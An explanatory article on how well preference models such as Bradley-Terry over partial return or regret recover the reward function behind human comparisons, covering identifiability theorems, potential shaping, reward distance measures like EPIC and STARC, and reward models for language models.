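# How well preference models recover the reward behind human comparisons

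## What does it mean to recover a reward from comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that follows each action, and a designer normally has to write its formula. That is easy for chess (a point for a win) but hard for scrambling an egg, where a careless formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Instead, one can show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for neural networks. Non-experts compared clips one to two seconds long, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their judgements were enough for agents to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested. Developers of language models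 later adopted the same approach.

An annotator's answer shows which of two clips she prefers, but not the numerical rewards behind that preference. To infer those rewards, a researcher has to assume a preference model, which is a formula that gives the probability of each answer for any given reward function. Suppose the answers come from some hidden reward function, called the ground-truth reward. The question is when a learner can recover it from the answers alone. Researchers disagree about which preference model is right, and they also use "recover" to mean several different things.

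### Tasks, rewards and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (positions on a board, poses of a robot), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number the agent collects when it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′.

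The return of a course of behaviour is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts for 8.1. Setting γ = 1, which means no discounting, is common for tasks that end. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's, whatever the starting state.

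Three further quantities measure the quality of single decisions. The optimal value V(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally from then on. The optimal advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Suppose an agent in a corridor receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the door, with no discounting. Two cells from the door, the value is −2. A step towards the door keeps the expected total at −2, so its advantage is 0. A step away leaves the agent three steps from the door, which adds two steps to the route and gives a total of −4 and an advantage of −2.

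### From scores to choices and back

Annotators compare two segments, which are short sequences of states and actions, without seeing any reward. Each comparison is recorded as the two segments and a label. The label puts all its weight on the preferred segment, or half on each if the annotator is indifferent. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that an annotator could not compare.

A preference model first computes a score for each segment from the reward function. For Christiano and colleagues the score was the partial return, the sum of rewards collected within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, the amount by which the segment's decisions fall short of optimal ones in expected reward, with lower regret giving a higher score. A link function then turns the gap between two scores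 into a probability. Nearly all of this literature uses the logistic curve:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the scores. This is logistic choice, also known as the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

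Suppose three clips A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers A, and the same probability that an annotator prefers B to C. The gap between A and C is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Fitting reverses this calculation. If annotators choose A over B 73 times in 100, the estimated gap is the log-odds, log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If they choose A 88 times in 100, the estimated gap is about 2. Some people choose B over A, and the frequency of this inconsistency indicates the size of the gap.

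With real data nobody compares the same two clips a hundred times. The reward function is usually a neural network that assigns rewards to all states and actions at once, and the learner adjusts it until the predicted probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)],

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ₁ and μ₂ are the weights in the label. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded answers. For the pair A and B, with A chosen 73% of the time, the average loss per comparison is 0.693 if the learner supposes no gap, 0.665 if it supposes a gap of 2, and 0.582 at the correct gap of 1. Under the formula an annotator almost never picks the worse segment once the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted that people are so reliable,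 and built in a 10% chance that an answer is uniformly random.

The full form of logistic choice has one more parameter, the temperature, which divides the gap between two scores before it is converted to a probability. At a high temperature, choices are close to a coin toss. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option approaches 1. Comparisons alone cannot separate temperature from the scale of the reward. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 produce the same choice probabilities as scores of 20, 10 and 0 at temperature 10, so the same records could come from an annotator who is careful about small differences or one who is careless about large ones. Knox and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and let the scale of the learned reward account for it. They mention that a separate temperature is still useful when the loss function has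 other terms, which a change in the scale of the reward might disrupt.

### Four standards of recovery

By the strictest standard, recovering a reward means matching its value everywhere. Comparisons cannot achieve this because they do not determine the reward's scale. They also do not determine its zero point when segments have equal length and are scored by undiscounted partial return, because adding a constant to every reward shifts both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation.

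Most uses also do not require exact values. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), the data are sufficient for an application if all the reward functions they cannot distinguish lead to the same result in that application, however many there are.

A looser standard requires only that the recovered reward rank behaviours in the same order as the true reward. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for language models only has to get the order right, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is plausible when the task is to pick the best of several finished answers, but the standard is too weak when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe action always yields a reward of 4 and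 a risky one yields 0 or 9 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, 4.5 against 4. Taking the square root of each reward keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the safe action better, 2 against 1.5. For sequential tasks, the recovered reward therefore has to rank policies correctly by expected return, as well as individual outcomes.

A still weaker requirement is that the learned reward have the same optimal policies as the ground-truth reward. Knox and colleagues base their definition of an identifiable preference model on this requirement. A learned reward can meet it and still rank the options below the best one wrongly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a simple case where that matters. An agent can reach three states, and the learned reward correctly identifies the best one but swaps the other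 two. The error has no effect while the best state is reachable, but if that state later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the worst one. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement learning often fails to reach an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only which ones are best.

The last standard is how much ground-truth reward a policy collects after being trained on the learned reward. This is a matter of degree, which suits finite data, and a mistake in rarely visited states may lower the result very little. It is also what a user ultimately cares about. But Gleave and colleagues point out that a good learned reward can fail this test because the training algorithm failed to optimise it, and a bad one can pass because its faults do not show in the test environment.

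If two rewards rank all policies the same way, they have the same optimal policies, so an agent that finds an optimal policy for one earns the maximum return under both. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a high return in one environment is weaker evidence that a learner has recovered the reward than matching optimal policies or a matching ranking of all policies.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

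When the ground-truth reward is available, a researcher can compare it with the learned reward directly, but simply subtracting one from the other is misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward multiplied by a thousand is numerically far from the original but ranks policies identically. It also notes that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite order.

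Rewards can also differ harmlessly by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a path, and in the long run only a term for the starting state remains, which no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A reward given only at the goal and one given for each step towards it can look quite different even when they differ only by shaping and scale.

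Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. The calculation begins by replacing each reward with a standard version that is identical for all its shaped copies:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much ground-truth return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one of the two rewards, as long as the sampled transitions cover what the optimal policies do. In one of their examples, two rewards on a small grid have the same best route when every move succeeds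 and different best routes when the agent may slip off a ledge. Training a policy on the slip-free grid would not reveal the difference. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

The coverage condition matters because a reward can be close to the true one on the sampled transitions and still train a much worse policy. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that equals the true reward except near a decoy, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on transitions from a randomly acting agent, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 of a reward learned from comparisons. Yet the policy trained on the decoy reward scored −30.4 under the true reward, against −5.6 for the policy trained on the learned reward. The decoy reward's distance rose to 0.397 when the sample mixed random and expert behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*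 (2025) examines how to compare rewards when transitions are sparse.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also take the environment's transition probabilities into account. It treats two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide the same expected reward among the possible results of an action. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in a given environment, it bounds the worst-case loss of return from above and below, so the distance is small exactly when that loss is small. EPIC lacks these guarantees when the loss is measured relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, and the comparable STARC distance had 0.856. The improvement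 is moderate, and a STARC distance applies to only one environment, whereas EPIC is meant to hold when the environment changes. Estimates can also be rough in large tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the alternative rewards in the expected order.

### The logic of a synthetic test

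With human annotators nobody knows the ground-truth reward, and so nobody can check directly whether a learner has found it. Much of the evidence in this field therefore comes from synthetic preferences, which a program produces from a reward that the experimenter chose. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a task and a ground-truth reward function.
2. Collect segments of behaviour and form pairs.
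3. Compute the score of each segment from the ground-truth reward, turn the gap into a probability with a preference model, and draw a label at random with that probability.
4. Withhold the reward and give the learner only the segments and labels.
5. Fit a reward function by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
6. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the fitted reward.
7. Score that policy with the ground-truth reward, or measure the distance between the two rewards.

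Experimenters vary nearly every step. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) follows the recipe closely. It samples 3,000 pairs for each of five random seeds, draws labels from a logistic choice model with known parameters, and refits the parameters by maximum likelihood. In step 3, the program that Christiano and colleagues used always chose the segment with more reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) replaces a growing share of an expert policy's actions, from none to all, with random ones, so that the pairs span good and bad behaviour. Its largest dataset has 324 trajectories, which give 52,326 possible pairs, far more than most projects could ask people to judge. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites cost as its reason for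 using synthetic labels.

Such a test gives the experimenter control over how the labels are generated. If the same preference model generates the labels and fits them, any shortfall comes from the quantity of data, the choice of segments, the fitting or the search for a policy. If the experimenter then changes only the model that generates the labels, the additional shortfall measures the effect of fitting with the wrong preference model. Recovering a reward from logistic labels shows that a learner would work for annotators who follow logistic choice, but it is not evidence that people choose that way. Knox and colleagues call this kind of analysis normative because it concerns which preference model people would ideally follow, and they distinguish it from the descriptive question of which model fits human answers.

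Christiano and colleagues found direct evidence that the reward behind human comparisons can differ from a task's official reward. They trained agents on the same tasks using comparisons from either human contractors or a program that judged by the official reward. On some tasks, agents trained on the human comparisons did better than agents trained directly on the official reward. The researchers attributed this to people giving credit for progress that the official reward did not count. On those tasks, the human answers evidently differed from the program's by more than noise.

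### When the assumed model is wrong

If annotators do not choose as the learner assumes, there is a misspecification, and more data will not remove it. Statisticians know in general where the estimate ends up. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the result in a few lines. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the distribution that the learner's model predicts for some setting of its parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the highest average of log f over the observations. With unlimited data that average approaches its expectation, and

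E[log f] = E[log g] − D(g‖f), where D(g‖f) = E[log(g/f)].

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The first term does not depend on the parameters, so the member of the assumed family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution has the highest likelihood. This closest member is the true distribution itself if the family includes it. Otherwise, given some technical conditions and a unique closest member, the estimate still converges to that member, even though it did not generate the data. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) traces the idea from Huber through Akaike, who connected it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in 1972, to White's work in the early 1980s. *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling*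 (2026) restates it for data that arrive in batches.

"Closest" here refers to choice probabilities. Two reward functions may predict nearly the same choices and still be far apart as rewards. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. Closeness also depends on which pairs of segments annotators compare, because the divergence is a sum over pairs, each weighted by how often it appears in the data. Suppose that people choose clip A over B and B over C 73% of the time, as before, but A over C only 80% of the time. No set of scores fits all three figures, because the first two imply a gap of 2 between A and C and the third implies 1.39. If the three pairs appear equally often, the fit puts neighbouring clips 0.82 apart. That gap falls to 0.69 if nearly all comparisons are between A and C, and rises to 1 if hardly any are. The order of the clips stays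 the same, but the learned values depend on which pairs the experimenter showed.

Sometimes the fitted reward also gets the order of the answers wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy itself implies a reward, and a policy with few adjustable parameters can imply only a narrow set of reward functions. In the paper's example, three possible answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that can raise the probability of the answer worth 2 only by lowering that of the answer worth 3. Most of the comparisons are between the answers worth 2 and 1, so fitting them raises the probability of the answer worth 2 and lowers that of the best answer. If that pair dominates the data,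 the fitted reward implies that people prefer the answer worth 2 to the answer worth 3 about 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. The policy's average reward is lower after training than before. The example assumes unlimited labels that follow logistic choice exactly, so the failure comes entirely from the narrow set of rewards the policy can represent.

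## Which rewards could unlimited comparisons tell apart?

If annotators follow a known preference model exactly, a learner with unlimited answers from them knows the exact probability that an annotator prefers one segment to the other, for every pair in the data. With logistic choice, these probabilities determine the gaps between the segments' scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists studies from 2004 to 2023 showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Recovering a reward function is harder because each segment's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and different reward functions can produce the same gaps between scores. If two reward functions lead to identical preference probabilities on every pair, no amount of data can tell them apart.

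Any reward that fits the data will do if the remaining ambiguity cannot affect the result it is used to compute. A quantity is invariant to a change in the reward if the change does not affect it. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes leave the comparison probabilities unchanged, and which leave a result such as the set of optimal policies unchanged. If a quantity is invariant to a change, so is anything computed from that quantity alone. For example, two rewards with the same Q-values have the same optimal advantages and optimal policies.

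### Potential shaping in a small corridor

The most important invisible change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Take a corridor with three cells: a start, a middle and a door that ends the episode. The ground-truth reward is 1 for stepping through the door and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential Φ be 0.5 in the middle cell and 0 in the other two. (Φ always has to be zero where an episode ends.)

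| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Middle to door | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward differs from the original on individual steps, since it is positive for each step toward the door and negative for each step back. But the direct walk to the door has the same return under both, with 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the shaped one. A walk that goes back to the start once before reaching the door has a return of 0.729 under both.

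The added terms sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) over a fragment of n steps, and to −Φ(start) over a complete walk. If Φ(start) were 0.2, the return of every walk from the start would fall by 0.2, and the difference between any two walks' returns would stay the same. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, does not change.

### Annotators who judge by return

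Suppose an annotator sees only complete walks from the start and chooses between two walks with probability logistic in the difference between their returns. Under either reward, the annotator prefers the direct walk to the detour with probability 0.54. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind leave exactly two things undetermined: potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at all possible starting states, and the reward on transitions that an agent cannot reach from a starting state.

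Their proof begins by comparing every complete trajectory with a single reference trajectory. The log-odds give each trajectory's return relative to the reference's, so if two rewards both fit the data, their returns differ by the same constant on every complete trajectory. All continuations from a reachable state s can share the same path to s, so the two rewards' returns from s must also differ by the same amount on every continuation. This amount depends only on s and serves as Φ(s). The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′, so the two rewards differ on each step by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

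This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner collected the data. Shaping of this limited kind changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Rewards on unreachable transitions don't affect any policy's return.

Shorter fragments reveal more. Suppose the annotator compares a single step from start to middle with a single step from middle to start. Under the original reward both are worth 0 and the probability is 0.5. Under the shaped reward the gap is 0.95 and the probability of preferring the step forward is 0.72. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward on every possible transition. Only impossible transitions, such as a jump through a wall, stay open. The proof takes one line. A fragment of zero steps has a return of 0, so comparing it with a fragment of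 one step gives

R(s, a, s′) = T log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of preferring the step to nothing and T is the temperature.

The result depends on being able to ask a wide range of questions, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One such question, whether someone would rather see a robot take a step or see nothing, is hard to imagine asking. Comparing a one-step fragment with a two-step fragment would be less odd and would also fix the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to the reward raises the return of the longer fragment by more. But this works only if the fragments in a pair differ in length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens if fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

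### Annotators who judge by regret

Knox and colleagues ask a different question about a more ordinary dataset, in which all segments have the same length n and every possible pair appears infinitely often. The learner has to infer both the reward and the discount factor. A preference model is identifiable if, for any environment and any n, every combination of reward and discount that best fits the data has the same set of optimal policies as the ground truth.

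They prove that regret passes this test. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, the best fit reproduces every choice probability. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time, so these probabilities rank all segments from lowest regret to highest. A segment's regret is zero if all its actions are optimal, and positive otherwise, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those that contain only optimal actions.

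Every optimal action appears in one of these segments, because a segment can begin with that action and continue optimally. The top group therefore gives all the optimal actions in each state, which determine the set of optimal policies. The ground-truth reward and the fitted reward produce the same order of segments, so they have the same top group and the same optimal policies.

This argument requires only that annotators choose the segment with lower regret with probability above one half, and choose each segment with probability exactly one half when the regrets are tied. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it applies even to annotators who never make a mistake.

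The conclusion is much weaker than recovering the reward. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to a door, without discounting. One reward gives −1 for every step, and another gives 0 for each step towards the door and −2 for each step away. The second is the first plus potential-based shaping, with the first reward's optimal value V as the potential. Every segment has the same regret under both rewards, so no set of regret comparisons can tell them apart. An annotator who judged by return would score a single step towards the door at −1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

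With logistic choice, regret comparisons determine more than the theorem requires. When annotators compare a segment of optimal actions with one that begins with some action a in state s and then continues optimally, the log-odds of choosing the first equal −A(s, a). The data therefore give the optimal advantage A(s, a) of every action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known discount, the optimal advantage determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution divides an action's expected reward differently among its possible outcomes. Both changes preserve the order of all policies in the environment where the annotators made their comparisons.

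### Two things that return comparisons can miss

Knox and colleagues also prove that the partial return model can fail their test. One of their three arguments concerns noiseless answers, which reveal only the order of the returns. The other two also apply to logistic choice.

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. The constant is harmless if all trajectories from a state have the same length or the task never ends, because every policy then gains the same amount. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant rewards prolonging the episode.

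Suppose an agent in a corridor with a door gets a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.9. From two cells away, walking to the door has a return of −1.9, and never reaching it has a return of −10. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 1.9 and 10, so the agent should now avoid the door. Annotators who judge single steps by return are indifferent between all steps under both rewards. For steps taken from the cell next to the door, an annotator who judges by regret prefers stepping through the door to stepping away with probability 0.85 under the original reward and close to 0 under the shifted one.

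Knox and colleagues report that the partial return model performs catastrophically in grid worlds with episodes of variable length unless they correct for the constant shift in reward. They suspect this problem partly explains why researchers so often give all tasks a fixed length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compensates by adding 50 segment pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset. Comparisons also reveal the constant if one segment in a pair reaches the end of the episode early and the learner treats all later rewards as zero, because the constant then applies to fewer steps in that segment.

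The other failure is that comparisons of one-step segments by partial return don't reveal the discount factor, γ. A one-step segment has no later rewards to discount, so its partial return is its immediate reward. Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or take nothing now and 6 on the next step. Comparisons of single steps can determine the gaps between 5, 0 and 6 but not which choice is better, because waiting is worth 5.4 if γ is 0.9 and 4.8 if γ is 0.8. Regret depends on γ even in one-step segments, so an annotator who judges by regret prefers waiting with probability 0.60 when γ is 0.9 and 0.45 when it is 0.8.

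Even so, regret comparisons do not reveal the discount itself. At γ = 0.9, the advantages are 0 for waiting and −0.4 for taking 5. A learner could fit the same one-step answers with a reward of −0.4 for taking 5, 0 for everything else, and any discount. Waiting is still the best choice, as the theorem guarantees, but the fitted discount carries no information about the annotator's patience.

Knox and colleagues assume that people discount later rewards exponentially, but people may not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents who discount in other ways, such as giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. Before buying the membership,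 the agent values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from agents with such preferences do not identify the correct optimal policy. Their result does not cover comparisons, but it suggests a difficulty for regret, which measures a shortfall from optimal behaviour, because such an agent's optimal plan depends on when it is evaluated.

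### Why the theorems do not conflict

The results of Skalse and colleagues and those of Knox and colleagues are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data and different standards of recovery. On a quick reading, they seem to conflict: Skalse and colleagues seem to show that logistic comparisons of returns recover the reward, and Knox and colleagues that they do not.

| Source | Comparisons | Discount | What the data determine | What can remain open |
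|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Returns of possible fragments of any length, including zero | Known | Reward on every possible transition | Impossible transitions |
| Skalse and colleagues | Returns of complete trajectories from starting states | Known | Order of all policies | Shaping with equal potential at all starts; unreachable transitions |
| Knox and colleagues | Returns of segments of one fixed length | Unknown | In some tasks, not even the optimal policies | A constant per step; the discount, if segments have one step |
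| Knox and colleagues | Regrets of segments of one fixed length | Unknown | Set of optimal policies | Shaping; the division of reward among an action's outcomes |

Knox and colleagues' annotators only compare segments of equal length, so their choices can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Skalse and colleagues' annotators can reveal it with a single comparison that includes a zero-step fragment. Skalse and colleagues also avoid the problem of the discount by assuming that the learner already knows it. They apply a stricter standard too, asking which rewards remain possible as well as whether the optimal policies are right.

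Knox and colleagues give another explanation, that Skalse and colleagues changed the problem by letting annotators compare probability distributions over trajectories. This describes one result in Skalse and colleagues' published paper, which shows that such preferences determine the reward except for its scale, limited shaping and its values on unreachable transitions. But the theorems in the table concern ordinary pairs.

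Return comparisons are more informative if some pairs have segments of different lengths and the designer fixes the discount in advance. Regret comparisons can identify the optimal policies without either precaution, but only if annotators can recognise optimal behaviour.

### Answers to the same prompt

People who label data for language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward of answer y to prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt. Then

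r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gap between any two of those rewards unchanged, so the logistic probability of preferring one response to the other is unchanged too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also shows this. Unlimited comparisons within prompts therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined.

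This is potential shaping in a one-step task. The prompt is the starting state, the answer is a single action that ends the episode, and c(x) equals −Φ(x). In Skalse and colleagues' theorem, Φ must be equal at all starting states because their annotators also compare trajectories with different starts. If annotators never compare answers across prompts, each starting state can have its own constant.

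The regret model and the return model are equivalent in this setting. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide for deterministic segments that share a starting state and end the episode. The regret of an answer is the reward of the best possible answer to that prompt minus the reward of the answer given, so the best answer's reward cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

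The constants don't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, but they do affect comparisons across prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt are worth 3 and 2, and the answers to another are worth 1 and 0. A developer who keeps the best two of the four for training should keep both answers to the first prompt. If the learned reward adds 4 to each answer to the second prompt and nothing to the others, the second prompt's answers score 5 and 4, and the developer keeps those instead. *WildReward* (2026) describes another use that needs comparable scores, which is applying a single threshold to filter out unacceptable answers to any prompt.

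*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters for existing reward models. It took 378 prompts with four answers each, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of answers. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would average 3.73. Most of the shortfall from 3.73, between 0.36 and 0.48 points, came from selecting too many answers to some prompts and too few to others. Wrong rankings within prompts accounted for no more than 0.055 points.

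The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score on separately generated answers to the same prompt. This did not change any within-prompt ranking, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, so the original scores had contained useful information about differences between prompts. That is surprising for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, which lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, because comparisons within prompts do not guarantee sensible constants. A likely explanation is that a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts and cannot set each prompt's constant independently, so it may still arrive at fairly good ones.

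Linking the prompts would remove the ambiguity. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed set of items are identifiable up to a single shared constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. A graph is strongly connected when a chain of recorded wins leads from every item to every other. Comparisons made only within prompts leave the graph disconnected, so each prompt's scores have a separate constant.

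Asking people to compare answers to different prompts would link the rewards learned for each prompt, but *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this assumes one reward function behind all the judgements, with values comparable across prompts. The assumption is reasonable for two wordings of the same question, but it is much less clear that an annotator can say whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

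### Using the reward in another environment

All the theorems so far concern an agent that acts in the environment where the comparisons came from. Engineers often learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real machine, where actions have slightly different results. An ambiguity that was harmless in the simulator can then become serious.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and both have a true reward of 4. A learned reward of 104 for A and −96 for B also averages 4, so the action has the same value in this environment. In a new environment where B has a probability of 0.6, the true expected reward is still 4, but the learned expected reward is 0.4 × 104 − 0.6 × 96 = −16.

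Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be any size. For any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, the reward can be divided among the outcomes so that the old average stays the same and the new average equals any chosen number. The proof treats the two averages as equations for the rewards of the outcomes. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. The same learned reward can do this for all such actions at once.

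The result applies to any data that depend on the reward only through Q-values, including regret comparisons. The regret of an action, V(s) − Q(s, a), averages over outcomes, so an annotator who judges by regret gives a lucky and an unlucky result of the same action the same score. An annotator who judges fragments by return would score one outcome 104 and the other −96. Regret comparisons identify optimal policies under weaker conditions than return comparisons do, but sufficiently varied return comparisons yield a reward that is safer to use in a new environment. Even these comparisons contain no information about the reward for a transition that was impossible in the original environment but is possible in the new one.

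Skalse and colleagues note that their strong result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the learner can't divide it differently among the possible outcomes, but transfer can still fail. In the undiscounted corridor, suppose that pressing the left button moves the agent towards the door. The true reward is −1 per step, and the learner has fitted 0 for pressing left and −2 for pressing right, which produces the same regrets. If the buttons' wires are swapped on the real machine, the agent should press right under the true reward, but the learned reward makes it keep pressing left, away from the door.

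If the learner had stored the same numbers by destination, with 0 for arriving nearer the door and −2 for arriving farther away, the reward would still have worked after the change. Potential shaping is safe in every environment only when it depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

### More flexible preference models

Adding parameters to the logistic choice model may describe annotators better, but it also allows more explanations of the same answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators whose log-odds of choosing an answer equal the reward gap multiplied by their attention, plus a default leaning towards one of the options. If annotators choose one answer 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. That fits a reward gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 4 with a quarter of the attention, or no gap and a default of 1. If attention and defaults can vary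 freely from pair to pair, any reward function fits any set of comparison probabilities. The paper points out that neither more data nor a larger model can resolve this.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend the preference model to an annotator with several objectives, such as speed and safety. The annotator can also say that two trajectories are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The learner has to recover one reward for each objective. They note that adding a constant to the reward is the only invariance under a single objective, but there are others when there are more objectives.

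Their proposed model shows why. The gaps between two trajectories on each objective affect the probability of each answer only through their sum and spread. With three objectives, a trajectory that is better by 3 on one and equal on the others has gaps (3, 0, 0), which sum to 3 and have squared deviations from the mean that add up to 6. The gaps (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and spread, so the model gives each answer the same probability, even though a trajectory with these gaps is worse on one objective. Rotating all the gaps in this way turns one set of rewards into another that fits every comparison equally well. The rotation can change which trajectories are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other trajectory is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The purpose of learning several rewards is to find these trajectories.

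### When a second source of data helps

Adding a different kind of data can also reduce ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the possible rewards more than either alone if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. If one source already rules out every reward that the second does, the second adds nothing when data is unlimited.

Exact Q-values and exact episode returns complement each other. Q-values show potential shaping but not how reward is divided among outcomes, while episode returns show the division but miss some forms of shaping. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

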